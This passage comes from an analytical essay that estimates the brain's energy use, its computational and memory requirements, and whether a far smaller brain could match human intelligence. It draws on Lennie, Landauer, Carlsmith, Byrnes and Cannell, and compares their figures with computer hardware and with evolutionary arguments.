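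*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) scales up figures from rats to estimate how the human cortex divides its energy. The cortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy, or roughly 9 of its 20 watts.

| Use | Share of the cortex's energy |
|---|---|
| Resting potentials of neurons | 28% |
| Resting potentials of glia, the brain's support cells | 10% |
| Pumping ions back after spikes, including at synapses | 13% |
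| Releasing and recycling neurotransmitter | less than 2% |
| Upkeep, such as moving materials around inside cells | nearly half |

Most of the energy therefore goes to keeping neurons alive and ready to fire. Firing takes a small share only because it is rare. A single spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. About half of that powers voltage changes in the cells that receive the signal, and a third is used to carry the spike along the axon.

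Other budgets divide the energy differently. Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), the rodent study that Lennie built on, attributed 47% of signalling energy to spikes and 34% to their effects on receiving cells. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* argues that both early budgets assumed too low a chance that a spike releases neurotransmitter, and that synapses use the most energy once this is corrected. The synapses' share also seems to vary between regions of the same brain. Karbowski's *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* (2012) estimated that synapses use 56% of the energy in the adult human frontal cortex but only 15% in the temporal cortex.

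### Moving signals costs more than combining them

In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert (2021) classified spikes and neurotransmitter release as communication, and a neuron's combining of its inputs as computation. They estimated that the cortex uses 3.5 watts for communication and only 0.1 watts for computation, a ratio of 35 to 1. The ratio depends on where one draws the line between the two, and they drew it differently from earlier researchers. Computer chips can also use far more energy for communication than for computation. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

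Expensive spikes also mean that few neurons can be active at once. Lennie calculated that, after the cortex has paid for its upkeep and resting potentials, it has about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP a minute left for pumping ions back after spikes. That is 6.5 × 10¹⁸ a second. Each spike needs 2.2 billion for this pumping, and Lennie assumed 19 billion cortical neurons:

6.5 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per neuron per second

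The average cortical neuron has enough energy for one spike every six seconds. A neuron busy with a task might fire 50 times a second, so only about one in 312 could do this at the same time, and only if the rest were silent. Even when Lennie chose values that all lowered the estimated energy per spike, the sustainable average was still less than one spike a second. If cortical neurons averaged 13 spikes a second, the brain would use more energy than the whole body normally does.

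The brain seems to get around this by letting a few active neurons carry a lot of information. If exactly one neuron in a group of 312 fires, the group can represent 312 things. Nine neurons could represent more by firing in different combinations (2⁹ is 512), but on average four or five of them would have to be active. The brain uses extra cells to reduce the number of spikes. The alien might instead use fewer neurons that fire more often, although overlapping combinations are harder for other neurons to tell apart.

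### The least energy a bit can cost

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that anything must spend to erase one bit of information. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards, it has one known value, such as 0. The number of possible states has halved, which lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.693. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, that takes kT ln 2 of heat. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin:

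1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

This is the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist explained that the simple formula applies when both values of the bit are equally likely and all the heat goes to surroundings at one temperature. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

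Dividing the brain's power by the cost of a bit gives the most erasures it could pay for:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ per second

Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) gives a higher ceiling, 1.6 × 10²², because it uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The formula gives that value with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, so it is probably a mistake. It makes little difference to his argument.

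The Landauer limit does not rule out the alien. With 0.02 watts, a thousandth of the power our brains use, its brain could still perform 7 × 10¹⁸ bit erasures a second. Even if it needed the full 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Cotra assumed for a human brain, it could use about 7,000 erasures per operation.

### Eleven orders of magnitude, or none

The ceiling is the most computation that 20 watts could power, but it is a poor guide to how much the brain actually does.

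Sandberg also estimated how much information the brain actually loses. In a simulated network of simple neurons, any small uncertainty about the network's state grows, so a measurement of that state becomes less useful over time for predicting what the network will do next. Each time the range of possible states doubles, the observer loses one bit of information. The researchers who ran the simulation found a loss of about one bit per spike. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, the brain loses 10¹¹ bits a second. At the Landauer limit, that would take 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. The brain uses about 70 billion times as much.

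Sandberg calls the resulting minimum a very weak bound. It treats each spike as one yes-or-no decision and leaves out any useful work inside a neuron before it fires.

Other researchers have counted smaller events and concluded that the brain is much more efficient. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) treats each movement in the gate of an ion channel, a protein that lets ions through the membrane, as a logical operation. On that count, the cortex performs 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second and works at the Landauer limit. But sending one signal may require thousands of gates to move, so counting each movement as an operation makes the brain look efficient almost by definition.

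*Brain activity and cognition* reports that a blowfly uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 10,000 ATP molecules, for each bit of visual information. These figures don't match, since 10,000 ATP molecules supply about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, but both are far above the physical limit. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) found that a neuron seems to use more than 100 million times the minimum energy for the way it transforms signals. They attribute 99.998% of this energy to communication and predict that one aspect of the remaining computation is close to the limit. But removing communication would only cut energy use by a factor of 50,000, leaving it at least 2,000 times above the minimum. The rest of the reduction has to come from their new definition of computation.

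| What counts as a bit | Energy used, compared with the Landauer limit |
|---|---|
| One movement of an ion channel's gate | about the same |
| One bit of visual information in a blowfly | 300,000 to 17 million times |
| A neuron's transformation of its inputs | over 100 million times |
| One spike | about 70 billion times |

All four comparisons use the same physical limit. They disagree about which events in the brain matter for thinking, and thermodynamics can't settle that.

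Sandberg's remark that synapses are "fairly computationally efficient" has the same weakness, because a synapse can be efficient at what it does even if thinking doesn't require most of it. He divided his energy ceiling among the brain's synapses and compared each synapse's share with the arithmetic needed to simulate it using a detailed model of ion currents. The share was only about 17 times what the simulation needed, or 7 times with the corrected limit. But he points out that a simpler model of a neuron needs only 13 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 1,200 for the detailed one.

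### Why neurons can't keep shrinking

Ion channels are so small that heat alone can make them flip open or shut. A neuron has many channels, so one flipping by accident rarely matters, but a thinner axon has room for fewer. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes calculations by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues, who found that axons become impossibly noisy at 150 to 200 nanometres across. At that width, one channel opening by accident can set off a spike.

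The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six accidental spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Six a second is nearly 40 times the average rate that Lennie thought the cortex had enough energy to sustain, so unless one of the estimates is wrong, only a small share of our axons can fire by accident this often. Stiffer channels would cause fewer accidental spikes, but the cell would use more energy to open and close them.

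This is a serious problem for an alien that has all our neurons in a thousandth of the space. If everything in its brain were a tenth as wide as in ours, the average axon in the cortex would shrink from about 300 nanometres across to about 30, far below Laughlin's limit.

Lennie's measurements also show how much room the wiring would need. Each cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 4 kilometres of axon, which adds up to 1.9 million kilometres in the whole cortex, or about five times the distance to the Moon. If every axon were 150 nanometres wide, they would fill:

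π/4 × (1.5 × 10⁻⁷ m)² × 1.9 × 10⁹ m ≈ 34 cubic centimetres

The alien's entire brain is about 1.4 cubic centimetres. Neurons in a smaller brain are closer together, so their axons could be shorter. But even if every axon were a tenth as long, the axons would fill 3.4 cubic centimetres, more than twice the space available, without counting synapses or cell bodies. Tighter packing alone therefore can't fit a brain with axons like ours into that volume. The alien would need much less wiring or some other way to carry signals.

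Other wiring problems affect large brains more than small ones. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster. As brains grow, their axons don't thicken enough to make up for the longer distances. The white matter, which consists of long-distance axons, also expands faster than the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies. White matter makes up about half of the human brain, according to *Making BREAD*. The alien could manage with much less. Even if its axons were half as wide as ours and carried signals about 30% more slowly, signals would cross its brain in about a seventh of the time they take to cross ours.

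Heat would be harder to deal with. Our brains receive 750 to 1,000 millilitres of blood a minute, which carries away 20 watts while warming by only 0.3 to 0.4°C. If the alien's brain also produced 20 watts, the same flow would mean about ten times the brain's own volume of blood passing through it every second. Letting the blood warm by 3°C would reduce this to slightly more than the brain's volume each second, which is still far too much for living tissue. So the alien's brain would have to use far less energy as well as less space. Pigeon neurons use about a third as much energy as ours, but the alien's would have to use far less than that.

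### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that the brain runs on ten watts and argues that it is close to the best any conventional computer could do with that power. If he is right, engineers who match the brain will have little room left to improve their hardware, and AI is less likely to far surpass humans soon afterwards.

Heat disturbs a bit with only the Landauer energy so easily that the bit is wrong about half the time. Cannell says a reliable signal needs up to 50 times as much energy. He treats a wire as a chain of pieces about a nanometre long, each of which needs this much energy to pass a bit to the next. By this estimate, all the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt.

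Cannell estimates that the synapses need a similar amount, another 0.1 to 1 watt. He thinks of a synapse as multiplying an incoming signal by a stored strength, using ions to represent the quantities. Too few ions would make the result noisy, and he estimates that the more precise synapses need about 100,000. Together, the wiring and synapses would need 0.2 to 2 watts, so the energy efficiency of a ten-watt brain could not improve by much more than an order of magnitude or two.

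How close the brain is to the physical limit on energy depends greatly on how that limit is applied to wires. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, estimated in 1989 that a spike uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules to jump between two gaps in an axon's insulation, roughly a millimetre apart. That is 1.7 million times the Landauer limit if the whole jump counts as moving one bit, but less than twice the minimum if the limit applies separately to each of the million nanometres.

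*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a blog post by DaemonicSigil, rejects this way of counting. Erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy, but moving one does not. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. DaemonicSigil also argued that a computer can recover most of the energy behind a reliable bit when it erases it. Cannell assigns about 6,000 electronvolts to the multiplication done by a precise synapse, but DaemonicSigil argued that the minimum energy for doing it digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts.

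Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which throw this energy away, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. This concession is important because a limit on conventional computers, unlike the laws of thermodynamics, need not apply to other kinds of machines.

The wire model also had trouble with ordinary wires. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a small contest to check Cannell's claims. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, pointed out that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises almost everywhere at once, so the wire does not copy a bit from one nanometre to the next. Another winner, spxtr, worked through the figures for a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long:

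- One watt of signal goes in, and the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat.
- Enough signal comes out to carry up to about 160 billion bits a second.
- The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre, where a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

Cannell's minimum was about 10 femtojoules, more than 150 times as much. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became much more sceptical and concluded that the wire model was probably invalid.

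A coaxial cable is far too thick to connect neurons, though, and an axon, unlike a metal wire, has to rebuild the spike along the way by letting in more ions, which the cell must later pump out. Cannell's estimate may therefore be a reasonable limit for brains made of neurons, even if it is wrong for machines.

Leaving aside cooling and the machinery that keeps cells alive, Cannell thinks the brain is probably about ten times wider than it needs to be, and at most 100 times. At a tenth of its width, it would weigh 1.4 grams, the same as the alien's brain. But he argues that heat prevents this, because a brain that small using the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin.

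That temperature comes from a formula for an object that loses heat only by radiating it, like a rock in space. But blood cools a brain from inside, and a machine could use a much colder liquid. Cannell accepts that shorter wires would also produce less heat, but he expects the synapses to need just as much energy. Blood flow is a better guide to cooling than the formula, and it suggests that heat is a real obstacle for a living alien but a weaker one for an engineered brain.

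### Krauss's ten terawatts

The physicist Lawrence Krauss used the brain's efficiency to argue that human-level AI was a long way off. In a 2015 essay, he claimed that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. He put the brain at 10 watts, a trillion times less. Closing the gap would take about 40 doublings in computer efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

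Sandberg objected to nearly every step of Krauss's argument. Computers' energy efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would cut the wait to 63 years. Krauss didn't say how much computation he thought the brain performs, so Sandberg estimated it from Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts. The average computer in use at the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, so Krauss's machine would perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain.

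That average also included many old and inefficient computers. A good graphics chip of the time used about 0.04 nanojoules per operation, which would reduce the 10 terawatts to 16 gigawatts. Also replacing Krauss's implied figure with Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would reduce it to 40 kilowatts. Sandberg complained that people who pick a number of operations and then calculate the energy can get any answer they like.

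Sandberg's deeper objection is to Krauss's assumption that a machine must do as much processing as the brain to think as well as a person. A person might need an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer can do it in microseconds. Sandberg doubts that neurons are the problem, since someone could probably connect a group of them to sort quickly. People sort slowly because they use general-purpose thought, one deliberate step after another. He concludes that human-level AI might need far less energy than the brain, or far more, and that nobody can say which without understanding intelligence better.

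### Efficient parts and wasteful methods

The energy needed for any piece of thinking depends on two things:

energy per task = energy per operation × number of operations

Landauer's limit and the noise in ion channels constrain how little energy each neuron can use. The number of neurons a brain needs depends on its algorithm. An alien as intelligent as a human but with fewer neurons could therefore exist even if no neuron could use less energy than ours.

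Cannell also argues that the brain's circuits are efficient, mostly on evidence from vision. People can recognise what they see in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to 100 steps between groups of neurons, so there can't be many steps to cut. But a process with few steps can still use far more neurons than necessary at each one. Cannell also says in a footnote that he has not considered the methods people learn, such as those they use to discover new theories of physics, and human-level cognition includes such methods.

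Suppose two identical computers each put a million names in alphabetical order. One runs a program that compares every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The other runs a program that sorts small groups and merges them, which takes about 20 million. The first program uses roughly 25,000 times as much energy, even if the chips are as efficient as physics allows.

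## How much computation and memory does human-level thought need?

Cotra's forecast drew on a report by her colleague Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

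An amount of computation that is enough for human-level thought may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares his project to planning a brick bridge by studying an old bridge across the same river. The builder can count the old bridge's bricks to learn how many would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. An alien that matched our intelligence with a thousandth of our neurons would have a better design in this sense.

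| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting events at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up from the retina (1980s estimate) | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up from the retina (recent neural networks) | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limits | at most 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ |
| Communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

### Counting spikes at synapses

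Carlsmith gives most weight to a simple multiplication:

synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

- low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- high: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The firing rates are low because spikes use a lot of energy. Older estimates often assumed about 100 spikes a second, far more than Lennie's energy budget allows.

When a spike reaches a synapse, it pushes the next neuron's voltage up or down by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can represent this with one addition, which gives the low figure of 1 FLOP. In a real neuron the effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that simulating this takes 40 FLOP. He rounds up to 100 to leave room for details that nobody understands yet.

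A simulation also has to compute when each neuron fires. The simplest models need about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and a classic model of ion currents needs about a million. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as before. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which also stays within that range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he started from 1 FLOP per spike and then checked how much a 100-fold margin would cover.

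The biggest assumption is that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. If a computer had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Single neurons might also be more complicated than they are in simple models. One team trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and the network needed about 10 million FLOP per millisecond. At that rate, simulating a whole brain would take 10²¹ FLOP/s.

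Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower number more convincing. Neurons are noisy, so the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity reliably. In one study he cites, about ten variables were enough to describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A digital computer has no such noise and could perhaps store just those ten variables.

The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans a factor of 10,000, more than the alien's thousandfold advantage. Better measurements could narrow the range, but they would still show only how much computation our brains do.

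### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and multiply. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec tried this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec's experience with robot vision suggested that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations, and he assumed that the retina does this ten times a second for each fibre:

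1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain has at least 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and up to a million times as many synapses. If the retina's work takes an estimated 10⁹ calculations per second, scaling up by those ratios means the whole brain would need between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

But besides detecting edges and movement, the retina adjusts to changes in light and anticipates where a moving object is going. Artificial networks that predict the retina's spikes need far more computation, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina. Scaled up to the whole brain, that would be 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Part of the gap probably exists because reproducing every spike is harder than detecting edges for a robot. Carlsmith suspects that the newer networks are larger than they need to be, and treats their results as weak evidence.

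He also tried the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an artificial network that recognises objects in photographs, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, truly human-level recognition takes 100 times as much, or 10¹², and occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain:

10¹² ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

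10¹² ÷ 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex does much more than label pictures, and in mice it also responds to the animal's own movements. He compares estimating the share of it that the network replaces to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That share may not be a well-defined number.

### Limits and links

The remaining two methods rely less on details of how the brain works internally. The Landauer limit allows at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second on the brain's 20 watts. Arithmetic on two 8-bit numbers normally erases at least eight bits, so an ordinary computer using the same power could do at most about 10²¹ operations a second. Existing designs for multiplication circuits erase about 512 bits per multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹.

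This would also limit the brain if it worked like an ordinary computer. In principle, though, a machine can do almost any calculation while erasing very little information. Several of the physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith spoke to doubted that the brain works this way, and he largely defers to them.

The communication method counts how often signals cross the links of a network. AI Impacts estimated this rate for the brain, then looked at how much arithmetic a few existing computers do for each signal they send. If the brain had the same ratio of arithmetic to signals, it would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Nobody has shown that the brain has this ratio, and Carlsmith had not checked the estimate himself.

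### Does a mind need the whole brain?

The cerebellum holds about 80% of our neurons, but most of them have few synapses, so leaving it out would hardly lower an estimate based on synapses. It has only about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy. Carlsmith also thinks that some skills, such as surgery or calligraphy, probably depend on it.

Removing a hemisphere would save more. In one study he cites, IQ changed by less than 15 points after the operation in 34 of 53 patients. But even if half a brain were always enough, the estimate would only halve. A machine that did science could also do without a sense of smell. Together, these savings might reduce the estimate by a factor of two or three, far less than the factor of a thousand the alien needs.

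### Simulating a calculator

Byrnes (2023) argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough. He starts from Carlsmith's multiplication but uses 10¹⁴ synapses, because many neurons outside the cortex have far fewer synapses than cortical neurons. He also thinks that 0.1 spikes a second is a better guess than 1, and that one FLOP per spike is enough.

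Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card on sale at the time, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with that card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumed that researchers already knew how to build such an AI and had spent a few years making it more efficient.

Byrnes's main argument is an analogy. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate the chip in a pocket calculator, tracking thousands of transistors as they switch on and off until the simulated calculator displays the answer. The simulation takes vastly more computation. Byrnes thinks that simulating neurons to get thought is like simulating transistors to get multiplication. He suggests that programmers who understood the brain's methods could get by with perhaps 100 times less computation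 than a simulation of neurons would need, but admits that he offers no justification for that number.

Carlsmith works through a similar example with an actual chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one FLOP for each transistor at each tick:

2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The chip really performs about 10¹⁴, so the count is 200,000 times too high.

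In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, generally ran at 3 megahertz. One programmer's software for imitating it perfectly had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs with a few visual errors.

These examples show that counting parts can greatly overstate how much computation a job needs, but not how large the overstatement is for brains. Engineers design chips so that everything about a transistor except its ones and zeros can be ignored. Neurons were under no evolutionary pressure to work this way, so more of their physical detail may affect what we think. Carlsmith also warns that someone who doesn't understand a system can underestimate the computation it needs by choosing a level of description that leaves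 out something essential.

A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that the card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so most of the grid would be zeros, and the card would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to do the same work. The reader added that the card would have to fetch the synapses' strengths from memory at about 10¹⁴ bytes a second but can fetch only 10¹², so the job would take 100 cards. Byrnes replied that he doubted the brain gets much more thinking out of each FLOP than the language model GPT-3 does, and thought the reverse more likely. He told another reader that a program needn't copy the brain neuron by neuron, because programmers are free of many of the brain's constraints.

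### How much does a person know?

If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses stored one bit, together they would hold about 12,500 gigabytes. Measurements of storage per synapse range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, so the true capacity could be several times lower or higher.

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind the Landauer limit) estimated how quickly people take information into long-term memory and how quickly they lose it. From these rates, he concluded that an adult has learned about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

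Byrnes's own first estimate was 10 gigabytes. He guessed that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and that it held about 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on. That implies one gigabyte for a human. He thought that about a tenth of the cortex stores this sort of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which he thought was too high, if anything.

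In June 2024 Byrnes raised the figure to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes calculated that the text alone might take up 3 gigabytes, even efficiently compressed, which is 24 times Landauer's estimate for everything a person has learned.

| Estimate of what a person knows | Gigabytes | Synapses per bit |
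|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 0.125 | 100,000 |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 | 1,250 |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 100 | 125 |

Byrnes says the correction makes little difference to his conclusion, but it means the hardware would meet the requirement less easily. The RTX 4090 can read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, but 100 gigabytes only 10 times. It also has only 24 gigabytes of its own memory, so most of the knowledge would have to be stored elsewhere in the computer. That might be tolerable, because people seem to use only a little of what they know at any moment. For example, someone may not notice that a painting looks like an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing.

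The alien's 0.1 to 0.9 trillion synapses could store about 12 to 110 gigabytes at one bit each. That is plenty for Landauer's estimate, enough for Byrnes's first one, and at best just enough for his second. But the alien would have to use nearly every synapse for storage, and our brains appear to use at least a hundred synapses for each bit they keep.

Human behaviour seems to need even less information. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated that people's actions carry about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion bits a second. For example, a fast typist hits ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is predictable. Eighty years at 10 bits a second would come to about 3 gigabytes.

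A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would therefore use 10¹⁴ FLOP for each bit of behaviour. A small output can take a lot of computation, so this ratio is not necessarily a sign of waste. For example, a chess player choosing among 32 legal moves conveys only five bits, but may think for half an hour before moving.

### Why learning takes more room than knowledge

Byrnes suggests that a fact involved in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses, because synapses calculate as well as store information. For example, each patch of the visual cortex handles a small part of what we see and probably has to learn for itself how to detect an edge. A computer can learn this once and reuse it across the whole image.

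Learning also seems to need spare capacity. Suppose a child hears the word "dog" while looking at a brown spaniel in a garden. The word could mean that particular animal, all animals, brown things, or anything found in gardens. The child's brain has to keep some trace of each possibility until later examples show which is right. An adult only needs to keep the right meaning. Byrnes came to think that most of the brain's capacity might hold a huge number of unlikely guesses like these, in case one turns out to be true.

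Similarly, engineers usually get better results by training a large artificial network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Landauer, too, speculated that people can recall facts so flexibly because their brains have far more capacity than their knowledge takes up.

The alien's 1.4-gram brain might hold everything a capable adult knows and still be too small to have learned it. The alien could avoid this problem by learning in a larger brain or by being born with most of the knowledge. Similarly, an AI developer can train a model on a large computer and run a compressed copy on a small one. So even if a system needs little compute to run, it may need a lot to train.

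The reader who objected to Byrnes's hardware estimate argued that compact storage tends to be slow to use, just as a formula takes up less room than a table of answers but requires working each one out. If so, an estimate can't combine the smallest possible memory with the smallest possible amount of computation.

### Could a processor from 1982 think?

Yudkowsky has made the boldest claim about how little hardware a mind needs. Byrnes quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably run "human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", an Intel processor from 1982. Byrnes knows of no written argument for this claim.

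A 286 can address 16 megabytes of memory, or about 130 million bits. Landauer's estimate of what an adult knows is more than seven times that, and Byrnes's first estimate is about 600 times. The program would need space too. A very clever design might store less and compute the rest when needed, but a 286 runs at most a few million instructions per second, which severely limits how much it could compute that way.

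Vision would be harder still. If each of the optic nerve's million fibres sends a new value ten times a second, the processor would have to handle 10 million values a second, which is more than the number of instructions it can run in that time. This objection is weaker than the one about memory, though, because human-level cognition doesn't require sight, as blind scientists show.

The claim therefore looks wrong if human-level cognition requires knowing about as much as a human does. It is harder to refute for a mind that reasons well but knows little, because nobody has a good estimate of how much computation reasoning alone takes. Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't be surprised if human engineers got general intelligence to run on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Even if he is right, his prediction is little help in forecasting the next few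 decades.

### A proof that good predictors can't be simple

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved in 2006 that there is a minimum size for a powerful general predictor. He measured the complexity of a sequence of bits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The core of the proof is short:

1. Take any program P that looks at a sequence so far and guesses the next bit.
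2. Write a program that runs P, prints the opposite of its guess, and repeats.
3. P gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong.
4. The new program consists of P and a few extra instructions, so it is only slightly longer than P. Call the difference c bits.
5. If P can learn to predict every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, this sequence must be more complex than that. P must therefore be longer than n − c bits.

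No short program can learn to predict every pattern. To handle every pattern with a complexity of up to 8 billion bits, for example, a predictor would have to be about a gigabyte long.

The theorem doesn't establish how large n must be for human-level thought. It requires the predictor to succeed on every sequence up to the limit, including those built to defeat it, a demand no scientist faces. It also concerns the program's length, not its required speed, so it sets no minimum number of FLOP/s. Even if human-level thought did require a gigabyte, the alien's synapses could store at least 12 gigabytes.

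### Counting digital minds

More recent work considers populations of AI systems rather than single brains. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) predicts that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He expects demand to limit their number more than computing power will.

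Shiller's digital minds, which could include virtual friends and game characters, need not be as intelligent as humans. Computing power that is plentiful for them may not be enough for digital scientists. Shiller scores systems from 1 to 3 on each of five traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He then squares the total and divides by 225, the highest possible result. A system with the lowest score for intelligence and the highest for everything else would get 13² ÷ 225, or 75% of full marks.

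AI minds, as Shiller counts them, can share one stored copy of what they know, while each human brain has to store its own. One model running on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and he would count a hundred minds. Each conversation needs its own computation, but if the shared copy took up 100 gigabytes, it would come to one gigabyte per mind.

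## Would evolution have found a more efficient brain if one were possible?

Animals have had nervous systems for more than 500 million years, and brains have always used a lot of energy. If a gram of brain tissue could do the work of a kilogram, some lineage should perhaps have evolved such tissue by now. This argument lets us judge whether the alien is plausible without knowing how much computation thought requires, but it depends on how reliably natural selection finds more efficient brains.

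### The case that brains are already economical

Twenty watts comes to about 410 kilocalories a day. A mutation that cut a tenth off this without harming thought would have saved one of our ancestors 41 kilocalories of food every day. Savings like that can spread even if they help only slightly. In a standard approximation from population genetics, a mutation that gives its carriers a fraction s more surviving offspring spreads through a population of N animals in about this many generations:

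(2 ÷ s) × ln(2N)

A mutation with a 1% fitness advantage, if it survives, takes about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years for humans, to spread through a population of 10,000. About 98% of such mutations die out by chance while they are still rare, but similar ones keep arising over millions of years.

Kokotajlo gives other reasons to expect evolution to favour efficient brains. A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth harder. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances to kill the animal before it matured. Selection therefore favours instincts and clever circuits that produce the same ability with fewer neurons and less experience. Evolution can search for these without using extra resources, because millions of animals live and die anyway.

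A thousandfold reduction in brain size would be hard for evolution to miss. A rat's brain weighs about two grams, and mammals with brains that size or smaller have lived in enormous numbers for over 100 million years. They also breed quickly, which speeds up selection. If a two-gram brain could support human-level intelligence, we might expect a small mammal to have evolved it before a large ape did.

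### What selection could have missed

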